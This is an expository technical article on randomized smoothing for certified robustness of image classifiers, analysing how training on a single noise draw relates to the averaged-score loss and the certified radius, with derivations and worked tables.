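# Training on one noise draw and certifying on averaged predictions

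## Classifiers that add random noise and average their answers

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers, mostly of images, with a guarantee that no change to the pixels within a stated distance of a given image can change the predicted class. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs a neural network on each copy and combines the results. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first version with a proof, called PixelDP. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the technique its present name and the guarantee that most later work relies on. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still starts from the same set-up.

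These networks are usually trained on a single noisy copy of each image per step, even though the guarantee depends on an average over all possible noisy copies.

### Scores, losses and small perturbations

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the list has 3,072 entries. (ImageNet, the other collection that comes up constantly in this field, has larger images and 1,000 classes.) From this list the network computes one raw output $u_c$ for every class $c$, and a function named softmax turns the raw outputs into class scores:

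$$F_c(x) = \frac{e^{u_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{u_j(x)}}$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Training usually measures how wrong the scores are with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log F_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. A score of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Stochastic gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a small random batch of training images, computes how the loss on that batch would respond to a change in each of the network's weights, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

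Networks trained this way do well on ordinary images but can fail badly on doctored ones. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input, chosen by an attacker to produce a wrong prediction and often too faint for a person to notice. The usual measure of its size is L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. Cohen and colleagues note that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

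Many early defences trained networks to withstand the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke most of these defences. Researchers responded with certified defences, whose guarantee covers every perturbation up to some length, including any that future attacks might find.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the trained network predicts on a single input $x$. This is the base classifier. Now let $\varepsilon$ be one noise draw: a random value for each number in the image, independent of the others, from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when it runs on $x + \varepsilon$:

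$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This form is a hard vote, since each draw counts once, for its top class, however narrow the win. The alternative is a soft average, which keeps the scores themselves and takes their mean over the noise:

$$G(x) = E_\varepsilon\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The predicted class is then the one with the highest average score. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, define both forms and use the soft one for training and the hard one for the certificate. The two can disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives class A scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three draws. Class A wins the vote two to one, but its average score is only 0.43, so the soft form predicts class B.

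Nobody can compute these probabilities and means exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate them from noise draws, often 100,000 per image, and attach a confidence level to the result.

Most of the PixelDP networks add the noise after the first layer instead of to the image itself. Training could then make the first layer's outputs so large that the noise hardly matters, so Lecuyer and colleagues constrain the layer during training. For L2 perturbations, they make sure that a change of length $r$ in the image moves the layer's output by no more than $r$, so a guarantee that covers changes up to length $r$ at the noisy layer also covers changes up to length $r$ in the image.

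### Margins and the certified radius

The word "margin" has two meanings in this subject. The score margin at an input is the gap in vote share or average score between the top class and the runner-up. This gap is a difference between two probabilities, and sampling gives a good estimate of it. The input margin is the smallest distance one has to move from the input to change the prediction. A defender cares about the input margin, but it is extremely hard to compute for a deep network. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) call it the robust radius in *MACER* and think computing the L2 version is very likely NP-hard, which would mean that no known method can compute it both exactly and efficiently.

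The certified radius connects the two. It is a lower bound on the input margin of the smoothed classifier, and it needs only the vote shares. Let $p_A$ be the vote share of the top class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within L2 distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It sends 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.16 to about −1. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more classes, the simpler formula never overstates the radius, because the runner-up's probability is at most $1 - p_A$.

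In the two-class case, if 90% of the noisy copies centred on $x$ fall in the region where $f$ predicts class A, an attacker has to shift this cloud of copies until less than half of it lies in that region. The shift is shortest when the other 10% of the cloud all lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the shift. With Gaussian noise, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, so moving the centre that far ties the vote. Any other arrangement of the regions requires a shift at least as long. If the top class starts with a larger share, less of the cloud lies beyond the boundary, so the boundary is further out and the attacker has to shift the cloud further.

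| Vote share $p_A$ | Score margin (two classes) | Certified radius | Radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.28σ | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.33σ | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 3.09σ | 1.55 |

Between the last two rows, the score margin rises only from 0.98 to 0.998, but the radius grows by a third. Near the top of the scale, very small increases in the vote share make the radius much larger.

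With more than two classes, an attacker can take votes from the top class while adding votes to the runner-up. At distance $r$ from the input, a vote share that started at $p$ must lie between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$, a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* takes as its starting point. For example, a class with 90% of the vote still has at least 61% at a distance of one $\sigma$. On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the top class falls by at most $r/\sigma$ and the runner-up rises by at most $r/\sigma$, so they cannot meet before $2r/\sigma$ equals the initial gap between them. Solving for $r$ gives the formula. Salman and colleagues proved the same bound for the noise-average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so the formula also works for the soft average, with average scores in place of vote shares.

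No larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. The certificate proves robustness within that radius, but a particular classifier may be much more robust, so a small radius is only weak evidence of fragility. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, making the input margin infinite, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. If $f$ is a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, the certified radius equals the input margin.

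To score a whole classifier, researchers usually report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. At $r = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy. The results depend heavily on $\sigma$. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues got 77% at radius 0, 42% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1. With $\sigma = 1$, they got 47%, 34% and 22% at the same radii. More noise increases the certified radius for a given vote share, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

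A single-number alternative is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with every wrong prediction counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that raising the vote share on one easy image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the ACR as raising it on a very hard image from 0 to 0.76. A method can therefore raise its ACR by increasing the vote share on images it already gets right, and the paper recommends dropping the measure.

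### One noise draw in training, many at prediction

The certificate depends only on how the smoothed classifier behaves at prediction time, so the formula holds for any base classifier, however it was trained. In principle, one could take an ordinary network, add noise to its inputs after training, and certify the result.

In practice, smoothing a classifier trained without noise fails almost completely. Lecuyer and colleagues report "near-zero certified accuracy" when they leave the noise layer out of training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares plain randomized smoothing with and without training noise at $\sigma = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0 was 63.4% with training noise and 8.4% without it, which is worse than always predicting the same class. At radius 0.5, accuracy was 41.4% with training noise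 and 0.8% without it. On ImageNet, accuracy at radius 0 was 56.5% with training noise and 0.4% without it.

A network trained only on clean images has not trained on the kind of noisy inputs that decide the vote, so there is little reason to expect it to classify them correctly. The small changes that Gaussian noise makes in each of 3,072 dimensions add up, and the length of a typical draw is close to $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about 28 when $\sigma = 0.5$. The certified radii in the table above are around 1, so almost every noisy copy lies much further from the original image than any perturbation the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues describe clean and noisy images as virtually disjoint sets once the noise is moderately strong. With the prediction noise held at $\sigma = 0.5$, they also found lower certified accuracy when the training noise differed from it, and too little training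 noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

(There is a way round training the classifier on noise, which is to put a separate denoising network in front of it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers like this. The combination still has to classify noisy inputs well, but the denoiser does much of the work.)

PixelDP's training procedure adds one fresh noise draw to each example at each step, runs the network once on the result, and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to that single set of scores. At prediction time, the same network runs many times on the same image. Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 25 draws were enough to identify the top label, and that a certificate typically took about 300. They acknowledge that the two stages differ, writing that in training "we optimize for a single draw of noise". Cohen and colleagues used the same approach, with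 the noise added to the image.

In symbols, the one-draw loss and the averaged-score loss are

$$E_\varepsilon\big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log E_\varepsilon\big[F_y(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Two losses can be used to train a classifier on noisy copies of an input. The first takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's score for each copy and then averages the results. The second averages the scores and then takes the negative logarithm, which matches how a soft-average prediction is computed. The two losses are not equal in general, and by Jensen's inequality the first is always at least as large as the second. Standard training minimises the first. Neither loss includes the certified radius.

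Training on a single noise draw is attractive because it adds little computation. In the PixelDP experiments, a training step on the CIFAR-10 network took 0.65 seconds without noise and at most 0.66 seconds with it. Averaging over sixteen draws would require running the network sixteen times per image at every step.

Lecuyer and colleagues offer a brief interpretation, without proof, of why training on one noise draw per step works. If training raises the correct class's score at the points the noise is likely to reach, the average score of the correct class should rise and those of the other classes should fall, which widens the score margin. This leaves open why a loss computed on one noisy copy at a time should widen the margin of an average it never computes, and when it fails to. It also leaves open how much certified accuracy is lost by using a single draw, and how much two or sixteen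 draws per step would help.

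## How training on one noise draw works and what it minimises

One-draw training is ordinary training with one line of code added. When the noise goes on the image itself, Cohen and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Take a random batch of $B$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_B$ with their correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_B$.
2. For each image, draw fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ from $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$ and add it to the pixels.
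3. Run the network once on each noisy image to get the scores $F(x_i + \varepsilon_i)$.
4. Compute the mean cross-entropy over the batch, $-\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon_i)$.
5. Compute the gradient of this number with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a small step the opposite way.

An image gets a new noise draw each time it comes up in training, and the old draw is not stored. Cohen and colleagues also flip and crop the images at random. They add the noise before standardizing the colour channels, so that $\sigma$ and the certified radius stay in the original pixel units.

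If the noise enters after the first layer, the loop needs a sixth step. For L2 perturbations, Lecuyer and colleagues enforce their constraint on that layer by projecting its weights after every gradient step.

### Why one draw gives a usable gradient

Step 4 uses a single noisy copy of each image, but the loop as a whole lowers an average over all possible noise. Write $w$ for the weights. The objective is

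$$J(w) = E_{(x,y)}\, E_\varepsilon\big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon; w)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_w J(w) = E_{(x,y)}\, E_\varepsilon\big[-\nabla_w \log F_y(x+\varepsilon; w)\big]$$

Step 5 computes the expression inside the brackets for one image and one draw, so a one-draw gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$. The estimate can be far off on any given step, but its errors average out to zero, and with small steps they mostly cancel over the course of training. Stochastic gradient descent already relies on this property when it uses a batch of a hundred or so images in place of a training set of 50,000. Training on one draw samples the noise in the same way.

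Training also uses many noise draws per image. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) train their CIFAR-10 networks for 150 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each of the 50,000 training images therefore appears with about 150 different draws, for a total of 7.5 million noisy images. If each image kept one fixed draw instead, the network could fit those 50,000 noisy images closely and still do badly on new noise.

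Using 150 draws over the course of training is different from using 150 at once, because the weights change after every batch. The first and last draws for an image go through very different networks, so the loop never has 150 scores from the same network to average. Because the gradient is unbiased, training works to reduce the expected one-draw loss, but that may not be the right loss for a classifier that will average its predictions.

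### Averaging the losses or averaging the scores

Suppose one can afford $m$ draws per image at each step. There are two obvious things to do with them, and people describe both as "training with many draws". One can average the losses,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m -\log F_y(x+\varepsilon_i),$$

or average the scores and then take the loss,

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)\Big).$$

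With $m = 1$ the two formulas are identical. For any larger $m$ they are different objectives.

Averaging the losses leaves the objective alone. The expected value is the one-draw loss whatever $m$ is, and the extra draws only make the gradient less noisy. They are not even a very efficient way to do that. Let $a$ be the part of the gradient's variance that comes from the choice of image, and $c$ the part that comes from the noise on a given image. A batch of $B$ independently chosen images with $m$ draws each has gradient variance

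$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(a + \frac{c}{m}\Big)$$

If the hardware allows $N = Bm$ network runs per step, this equals $(ma + c)/N$, which is smallest at $m = 1$. For this objective, using the runs on more images is therefore better than using them on more draws of the same image.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, tried averaging the losses on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 draws per image. They were interested in fairness between classes, so they reported the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on its worst class and its best class. These are the worst-class figures:

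| Noise $\sigma$ | 1 draw | 10 draws | 25 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% | 76% | 78% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 68% | 65% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 51% | 52% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 28% | 27% | 3% |

The one-draw estimate is unbiased, so extra draws reduce its variance, not its "estimation bias" as Mohapatra and colleagues say. The objective is the same at 50 draws as at one, so the collapse at 50 seems more likely to come from the optimisation than from a more fundamental problem with noise augmentation, which is how they interpret it. For example, the learning rate may no longer suit the less noisy gradient. The gains at 10 and 25 draws must also come from the optimisation.

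Averaging the scores changes the objective, which can matter a great deal in practice. Salman and colleagues warn against confusing the average of the losses with the loss of the averaged score when searching for adversarial perturbations of a smoothed classifier. An attack that raises the average of the losses looks for an input that fools the base classifier despite the noise, while one that raises the loss of the averaged score attacks the smoothed classifier directly. Cohen and colleagues had little success with the first kind, and Salman and colleagues got much stronger attacks from the second.

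The logarithm of the average score over $m$ draws is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, and its gradient is biased too, as Salman and colleagues note for their attack. Training on scores averaged over $m$ draws therefore gives a biased gradient of the averaged-score loss, whereas one-draw training gives an unbiased gradient of the one-draw loss.

### The bound and the gap

The one-draw loss is never smaller than the averaged-score loss. For a fixed image and network, let $p = F_y(x+\varepsilon)$ be the score of the correct class on a random draw, with mean $\mu$. The one-draw loss is $E[-\log p]$ and the averaged-score loss is $-\log \mu$.

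The curve $-\log p$ bends upwards, so it lies on or above its tangent line at $\mu$:

$$-\log p \;\ge\; -\log\mu - \frac{p-\mu}{\mu}$$

Now average both sides over the noise. The last term vanishes, because $p - \mu$ has mean zero, and what remains is Jensen's inequality for this case:

$$E[-\log p] \;\ge\; -\log \mu$$

To see how far this upper bound lies above the averaged-score loss, keep one more term of the expansion around $\mu$. That term is $(p-\mu)^2/(2\mu^2)$, and its average is

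$$\text{gap} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\mu^2}$$

The gap is zero if the network gives the correct class the same score on every draw, and it grows as the scores spread out. Here are some examples in which the noise has only two equally likely outcomes:

| Correct-class scores | Averaged-score loss | One-draw loss | Gap | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |
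| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.399 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 and 0.41 | 0.357 | 0.451 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 2.308 | 1.614 | 0.480 |

The top three rows have the same average score, 0.7, so they have the same averaged-score loss. The one-draw loss differs between them and is lowest when the two draws agree. In the bottom row, the formula gives less than a third of the true gap. It is an approximation for scores that stay fairly close to their mean, and a network that gets some draws badly wrong produces scores outside that range.

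The one-draw loss equals the averaged-score loss plus the gap. Minimising the one-draw loss therefore favours both a higher average score for the correct class and less variation in that score between draws, even though no training step compares two draws. The logarithm in the loss penalises variation because a score below the average on one draw raises the loss by more than an equally large surplus on another draw lowers it.

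This built-in pressure towards agreement applies only to the correct class's score. If two draws both give the correct class 0.7 but divide the other 0.3 differently among the wrong classes, the loss is no higher than if they had divided it identically. The formula also fixes the strength of this pressure. Jeong and Shin add an explicit agreement penalty with an adjustable weight, which needs at least two draws per step because it compares predictions between draws.

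### How the bound tightens with more draws

This bound predates randomized smoothing. Noh, You and colleagues (2017) derived it in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* for noise on a network's hidden units. Their main case was dropout, which switches off a random subset of the hidden units at each training step. They treat the averaged-score loss as the true target and show that ordinary dropout training, which uses one random subset per example, minimises an upper bound on it. Their paper states this as a lower bound because it uses log-likelihoods, which are losses with the sign flipped. Jensen's inequality requires only a random score with a mean, so the noise need not be Gaussian and can enter anywhere in the network.

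Let $L_m$ be the expected loss when one averages the scores of $m$ draws. Then

$$L_1 \;\ge\; L_2 \;\ge\; L_3 \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; -\log\mu$$

Noh and colleagues take this result from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015), a paper about generative models. For two draws, Jensen's inequality implies that $-\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$ is at most the average of $-\log p_1$ and $-\log p_2$, and taking expectations gives $L_2 \le L_1$. In the general case, the average of $k$ draws equals the average of the means of randomly chosen subsets of $m$ draws, so the same inequality applies. The proof also shows that $L_m$ converges to $-\log\mu$ as $m$ grows, provided that the averaged quantity is bounded, as scores between 0 and 1 are.

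Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, worked out how fast this happens. They were studying a way of approximating probability distributions, but the algebra carries over. For large $m$,

$$L_m - (-\log\mu) \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2m\mu^2}$$

This is the earlier formula divided by $m$. The theorem's relevant condition is that the average of $1/p$ is finite, so scores cannot be too close to zero too often.

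If the scores are again 0.9 and 0.5, equally likely on each draw, the loss is 0.399 with one draw, 0.378 with two and 0.367 with four, against a limit of 0.357. Doubling the number of draws roughly halves the gap to that limit, so most of the change in the objective comes from the first few draws, at least when the scores do not vary wildly.

Noh and colleagues also show what averaging the scores does to the weight update. The gradient is a weighted sum of the ordinary one-draw gradients, and the weight on draw $i$ is its share of the total correct-class score:

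$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Averaging the losses would give every draw the weight $1/m$. Averaging the scores gives very different weights when the draws disagree. Suppose the correct class scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.01 on the other. Cross-entropy pushes up the raw output of the correct class with a strength of $1 - p$, which is 0.1 on the easy draw and 0.99 on the hard one. Averaging the losses weights both draws by $1/2$, so the hard draw gets about ten times as much correction as the easy one. With averaged scores, the weights are about 0.99 for the easy draw and 0.01 for the hard one, so the easy draw gets about nine times as much correction.

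Averaging the losses gives the most weight to draws that the network misclassifies, while averaging the scores gives little weight to a badly misclassified draw if the network does well on another draw of the same image. Averaging the scores can suit a smoothed classifier, which can still be right when the network misclassifies some draws, but each misclassified draw also shrinks the certified radius.

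Noh and colleagues tested score averaging on a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, with dropout. They ran each setting with three random seeds and measured the error on ordinary test images:

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw per step | 3.88% | 19.12% |
| 1 draw per step, 4 times as many steps | 4.48% | 20.70% |
| 4 draws per step, scores averaged | 3.58% | 18.01% |
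| 8 draws per step, scores averaged | 3.55% | 17.63% |

The second row compares using four draws per step with training for four times as many steps on one draw. Here the longer training made the error worse, while four draws per step improved it. Going from four draws to eight helped only a little on CIFAR-10 and somewhat more on CIFAR-100. On a test of answering questions about pictures, eight draws raised overall accuracy on open-ended questions only slightly, from 60.19% to 60.41%.

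The comparison doesn't include a run that averages the losses of four draws, so one cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new objective and how much from a less noisy gradient. These networks also predict with the usual dropout shortcut, a single run with rescaled activations, instead of averaging over noise, and the experiment didn't measure robustness. The experiment is decent evidence that score averaging can help training with noise, but weak evidence about certified accuracy.

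### Noise inside the network: Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues brought the bound into the literature on adversarial robustness in 2018, when they used it to justify a defence in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*. Their method adds a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution layer. They train with the one-draw loop, using a fresh draw in each noise layer at each update. To classify an image, they run the network several times and add up the class scores, so the prediction is a soft average. The name "self-ensemble" treats each setting of the noise as a slightly different network and the average as an ensemble of these networks, which takes up no extra memory.

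They needed an argument that the ensemble would be accurate, because here too adding noise only at test time greatly reduced accuracy, to about 20% on CIFAR-10 with no attack. Adding noise only in training also gave clearly lower accuracy under weak attacks than adding it in both training and testing. In their explanation, for which they credit Noh and colleagues, the training loss approximates the expected one-draw loss on new data. By Jensen's inequality, this expected loss is at least as large as the loss computed from the correct class's average score. That loss is in turn at least as large as the same loss computed for the predicted class, because the predicted class has the highest average score.

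The Jensen step is sound, and it fits this method particularly well because the method predicts from averaged scores. The useful conclusion comes just before the last step, which is true but doesn't help. The last step replaces the correct class with the predicted class, so the resulting quantity is just as small for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

Liu and colleagues have a second account of what the loop minimises. If the noise is very small, one can expand the loss around the noiseless network, which gives

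$$\text{one-draw loss} \;\approx\; \text{noiseless loss} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. On this account, training with noise is training without noise plus a penalty on curvature. They go on to interpret the penalty as a limit on how quickly the loss can change, but for that they assume that the loss is convex in the noise, which neural networks do not generally satisfy.

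The small-noise assumption is also doubtful. Their preferred setting adds noise with $\sigma = 0.2$, and a draw of that noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 11. A second-order expansion is not very reliable that far from the image, but the Jensen bound holds at any noise level.

Under a strong attack with limited distortion, the method kept about 86% accuracy, against 48% for the best earlier defence and less than 10% for an undefended network. It is an empirical defence and provides no certificate. The training loop has no counterpart to PixelDP's projection step, so nothing stops the outputs of the layers before the noise from growing until the noise hardly matters.

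### The argument in Cohen and colleagues' Appendix F

Cohen and colleagues give their own justification for one-draw training in Appendix F of their paper. It matters more than the earlier versions because their classifier predicts by hard vote. They start from a reasonable goal, which is to maximise the log of the correct class's vote share, summed over the $n$ training images:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log P_\varepsilon\big(f(x_i+\varepsilon) = y_i\big)$$

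A vote is a yes-or-no outcome for each draw, and it has no useful gradient. They therefore replace the vote with the softmax score, on the grounds that softmax is a smooth approximation to picking the largest output. The goal becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log E_\varepsilon\big[F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big]$$

which is the averaged-score loss with its sign flipped. Jensen's inequality then gives the lower bound

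$$\sum_{i=1}^n E_\varepsilon\big[\log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big]$$

and this is the one-draw loss with its sign flipped. (Mohapatra and colleagues recount the argument and call the one-draw loss a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's loss. For losses the inequality runs the other way.) Cohen and colleagues conclude that minimising the one-draw loss "will maximize" the averaged-score objective, and so will approximately maximise the vote objective.

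Neither half of that conclusion follows. Replacing the vote with softmax scores is accurate only if the scores are close to 0 or 1. With two classes, if a network gives the correct class 0.6 on every draw, that class wins every vote, but its average score is 0.6. With ten classes, the correct class could win every vote with an average score just above 0.1. Jeong and Shin object to the same substitution in two later training methods, MACER and the SmoothAdv method of Salman and colleagues. A classifier can have the largest possible certified radius without scores near 1, but a loss built on soft scores excludes such classifiers.

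A high average score implies a high vote share, although the converse does not hold. The correct class can lose a noise draw only if its score on that draw is at most one half. If its vote share is $v$, its average score $\mu$ is therefore at most $v + (1-v)/2$, which gives $v \ge 2\mu - 1$. For example, an average score of 0.95 guarantees at least 90% of the vote.

The step from the bound to the bounded quantity has a different problem. Pushing up a lower bound guarantees a minimum for the quantity above it, but the weights that give the highest bound need not give the highest value of the quantity itself. Three imaginary two-class networks, each with three equally likely noise draws on one image, show what can go wrong:

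| Network | Correct-class scores | Votes won | Averaged-score loss | One-draw loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 of 3 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.457 | 0.838 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

The one-draw loss is lower for network A, whose smoothed prediction is wrong, than for network B, whose smoothed prediction is right. This is because the single draw on which B scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, which outweighs B's two good draws. The averaged-score loss ranks A and B correctly, but it is lower for B than for C, even though C wins every vote. The one-draw loss ranks B and C correctly. Switching from the one-draw loss to the averaged-score loss would therefore fix the Jensen step of the argument, but it wouldn't make the loss agree with the vote.

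The conclusion does hold in the special case where the network can give the correct class a score of 1 on every draw of every training image. Both losses then reach zero together and the vote is unanimous. With heavy noise, the network probably can't do this for many images, because some draws obscure too much of the object.

In general, a low one-draw loss still guarantees a high average score for the correct class. If the loss on an image is $L$, that average score is at least $e^{-L}$. A loss of 0.1 guarantees an average score of at least 0.90 and a vote share of at least 0.80. Cohen and colleagues offered the appendix only as "some justification" and suspected that this way of training could be improved, perhaps by directly maximising certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

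## Why margins grow around the training points

According to Lecuyer and colleagues, training on one noise draw widens the score margin by raising the correct class's average score. Because the scores on each draw add up to 1, this lowers the other classes' average scores.

PixelDP's certificate depends on these averages. In its simplest version, which uses Laplace noise, the certificate covers a perturbation if the top class's average score is more than $e^{2k}$ times the runner-up's. The value of $k$ is proportional to the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the noise, so the certificate covers larger perturbations when the ratio between the two averages is larger.

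This explanation gives the right direction, but not how low the loss must be for a given radius. For the hard vote, a short calculation gives the required loss.

### From a low loss to a certified radius

If the base classifier gets a noise draw wrong, some other class scored at least as high as the correct one. The two scores add up to at most 1, so the correct class scored at most 1/2, and the loss on that draw was at least $\log 2$, or 0.693. The other draws can't have a loss below zero. If $L$ is an image's one-draw loss, averaged over all noise, the share of wrong votes is therefore at most $L/\log 2$. With the certified-radius formula of Cohen and colleagues, this gives

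$$p_A \ge 1 - \frac{L}{\log 2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \ge \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1 - \frac{L}{\log 2}\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is the vote share of the correct class.

| One-draw loss on the image | Guaranteed vote share | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.567 | 0.17σ |
| 0.2 | 0.711 | 0.56σ |
| 0.1 | 0.856 | 1.06σ |
| 0.05 | 0.928 | 1.46σ |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 2.19σ |

When the loss is above 0.347 (half of $\log 2$), the correct class might lose more than half of the votes, and the bound guarantees nothing.

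The bound is better than the one derived from the average score, which guarantees only about 0.81 of the vote at a loss of 0.1. It is also the best possible bound given only the loss, because a network that scores 1 on the draws it gets right and just under 1/2 on the others comes arbitrarily close to it. Real networks often score lower than that on the draws they get wrong. Each of those draws then has a loss above 0.693, so there must be fewer of them for the same total loss, and the true vote share is higher than the guarantee.

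The same reasoning works for a whole training set. If the mean loss over the images is $\bar L$, at most a fraction $\bar L/t$ of them can have a loss above $t$. The certified accuracy on the training images at radius $r$ is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{\bar L}{\log 2 \cdot \Phi(-r/\sigma)}$$

For a mean loss of 0.1, this guarantees that the smoothed classifier gets at least 71% of the training images right, but only 53% at a radius of $\sigma/2$ and 9% at a radius of $\sigma$. Lowering the mean loss to 0.01 raises the guarantee at radius $\sigma$ to 91%.

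So one-draw training widens margins around training images if it gets the loss low enough. But the guarantee is rather weak, and with heavy noise many images will have a loss above 0.347. A classifier simple enough to solve completely helps show why margins might grow even then.

### A linear classifier, with and without noise

A two-class linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the distance from an image to that boundary is

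$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

Cohen and colleagues work out what smoothing does to this classifier. Gaussian noise on the image adds a Gaussian random number to $w \cdot x + b$, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. This number is as likely to be positive as negative, so most noisy copies stay on the side where the image started. The smoothed classifier therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the base classifier. The share of copies that stay on the same side is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, and putting this into the radius formula gives

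$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(d/\sigma)\big) = d$$

The certified radius is the true distance to the boundary for any $\sigma$. Smoothing adds no robustness here, so any increase in the margin must come from training.

Suppose the classifier turns its output into scores with a two-class softmax. Without noise, the loss on a correctly classified image is $\log(1 + e^{-\|w\|d})$. Training can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up $w$ and $b$ together, which doesn't move the boundary. So even an image very close to the boundary can have a tiny loss.

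With noise this no longer works, because some noisy copies land on the wrong side of the boundary, and larger weights make the classifier more confidently wrong about them. Take one image from each class, at equal distances $d$ on either side of the boundary. The best length for $w$ is then $2d/\sigma^2$, and anything longer raises the one-draw loss. Here is the lowest loss that training can reach at each distance, from a numerical calculation:

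| Distance to the boundary | Vote share | Lowest one-draw loss | Radius guaranteed by that loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.69 | 0.58 | none |
| 1σ | 0.84 | 0.36 | none |
| 2σ | 0.977 | 0.060 | 1.36σ |
| 3σ | 0.9987 | 0.0038 | 2.54σ |

If the boundary is one $\sigma$ away from the images, training can only get the loss below 0.36 by moving the boundary further away. This is the clearest way in which one-draw training widens the input margin, and it happens even at losses where the general bound gives no guarantee. With many images, moving the boundary away from one may bring it closer to another, so training has to compromise between them.

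The last two rows of the table point to a weakness. Moving the boundary from 0.5σ to 1σ lowers the loss by 0.22, but moving it from 2σ to 3σ lowers it by less than 0.06.
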